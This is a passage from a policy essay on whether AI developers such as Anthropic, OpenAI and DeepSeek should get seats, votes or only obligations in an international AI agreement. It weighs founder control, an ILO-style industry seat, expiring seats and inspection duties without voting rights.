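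Anthropic's founders would decide most of what the company said in a negotiation, and the trustees could object. Other states might find this useful when they judge the company's promises. Founders who cannot easily lose control are better placed to keep a costly commitment than managers who fear their shareholders, as long as the founders remain committed to it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a sudden takeover harder.

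At other companies, founders don't share power with a trust or a charity. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders hold about half at its parent company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts Anthropic's seven founders with SpaceX, which owns xAI and whose own stock market listing concentrated power in Musk. The newspaper also reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise the issue. A DeepSeek delegate would have less freedom than any of these founders, because Beijing could tell DeepSeek how to vote.

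None of these arrangements gives the public a vote. The elected officials who supervise OpenAI's Foundation most closely are the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who answer to voters in those states. A patient in Kenya whose hospital relied on OpenAI's models could not remove them. The Foundation and the trust may make a company's promises more careful or durable, which would matter if the company signed a contract, but they do not entitle it to vote on rules for other people.

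### Testing the compromises

States could let companies speak but not vote, as the Security Council did in September. This would keep companies from giving the United States extra votes, and governments would remain responsible for the decision. States would also benefit from the developers' knowledge, especially if independent experts spoke at the same session, as Bengio did. But speaking would not commit a company to anything, and companies could still steer the agenda. States could reduce that risk by publishing what companies submit and setting the agenda before hearing from them.

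Alternatively, the whole industry could share one seat, balanced by a seat for workers or the public, in an arrangement modeled on the International Labour Organization. An industry seat would remain if any one company declined, and it would stop the United States from gaining a vote for each of its developers. But the companies might not agree on a delegate. Meta, Anthropic and DeepSeek have different views on openness and on slowing down, and their delegate could not make commitments for a company that disagreed.

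Deciding who should negotiate with the industry would also be hard. Chinasa Okolo, a Brookings fellow who attended the 2023 summit, complained that the main discussions there left out harms to the people who label training data. These people work in the AI industry, but their interests differ from those of a researcher at OpenAI or a translator who has lost a job to AI. Trade unions could speak for their own members, many of whom have little to do with AI.

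A campaign group could claim to speak for the public, but nobody would have elected it, and it might depend on the companies for money. The OpenAI Foundation gave grants to more than 200 organisations in 2025. Barring the public's delegate from accepting money from AI companies would help make it independent but would not give it a mandate.

A seat could also expire. MacAskill and Hadshar favour interim terms like Intelsat's for an AGI project, because they expect people to design a better system after more thought and with help from advanced AI. For companies, the simplest version would give a seat to any developer that trained models above a certain size. A developer that stopped, as Inflection did, would lose its seat without a vote.

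Having a company's seat expire answers the worry about entrenchment, but it does not make the company more accountable to the public or reduce the number of American seats. Its success would also depend on what happened if renewal talks failed. If the seat continued until states agreed to end it, the company and its home state could delay. Automatic expiry would be much safer for the other parties, because the company would have to persuade them to renew the seat. Even then, a company whose models had improved enormously in the meantime might be able to demand a better seat than the one it had lost.

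Finally, companies could accept obligations without gaining any power over the rules. OpenAI might sign an agreement to admit inspectors, report dangerous incidents and pay into a common fund, while only states voted on changes. The objection that OpenAI answers to its owners would not apply, because a company needs no mandate from anyone else to bind itself. This arrangement would also add no American votes, and it would not entrench today's leading companies if every developer above a certain size had to sign.

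Bremmer and Suleyman would object that companies should be involved in making the rules that bind them. But ordinary companies have to pay taxes even though they have no vote on tax law. They can give evidence to legislators and challenge a tax demand in court, and an AI agreement could offer similar protections through consultation and an independent tribunal. Without these protections, companies could legitimately complain if inspectors leaked their secrets or states changed a limit overnight.

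A developer that could easily defect might want more money or lighter duties in exchange for giving up a vote. States could agree to that if its cooperation was worth the concession. They would find it harder to deal with influence outside the agreement. OpenAI, for example, could accept every obligation, have no vote, and still influence how the American government votes.
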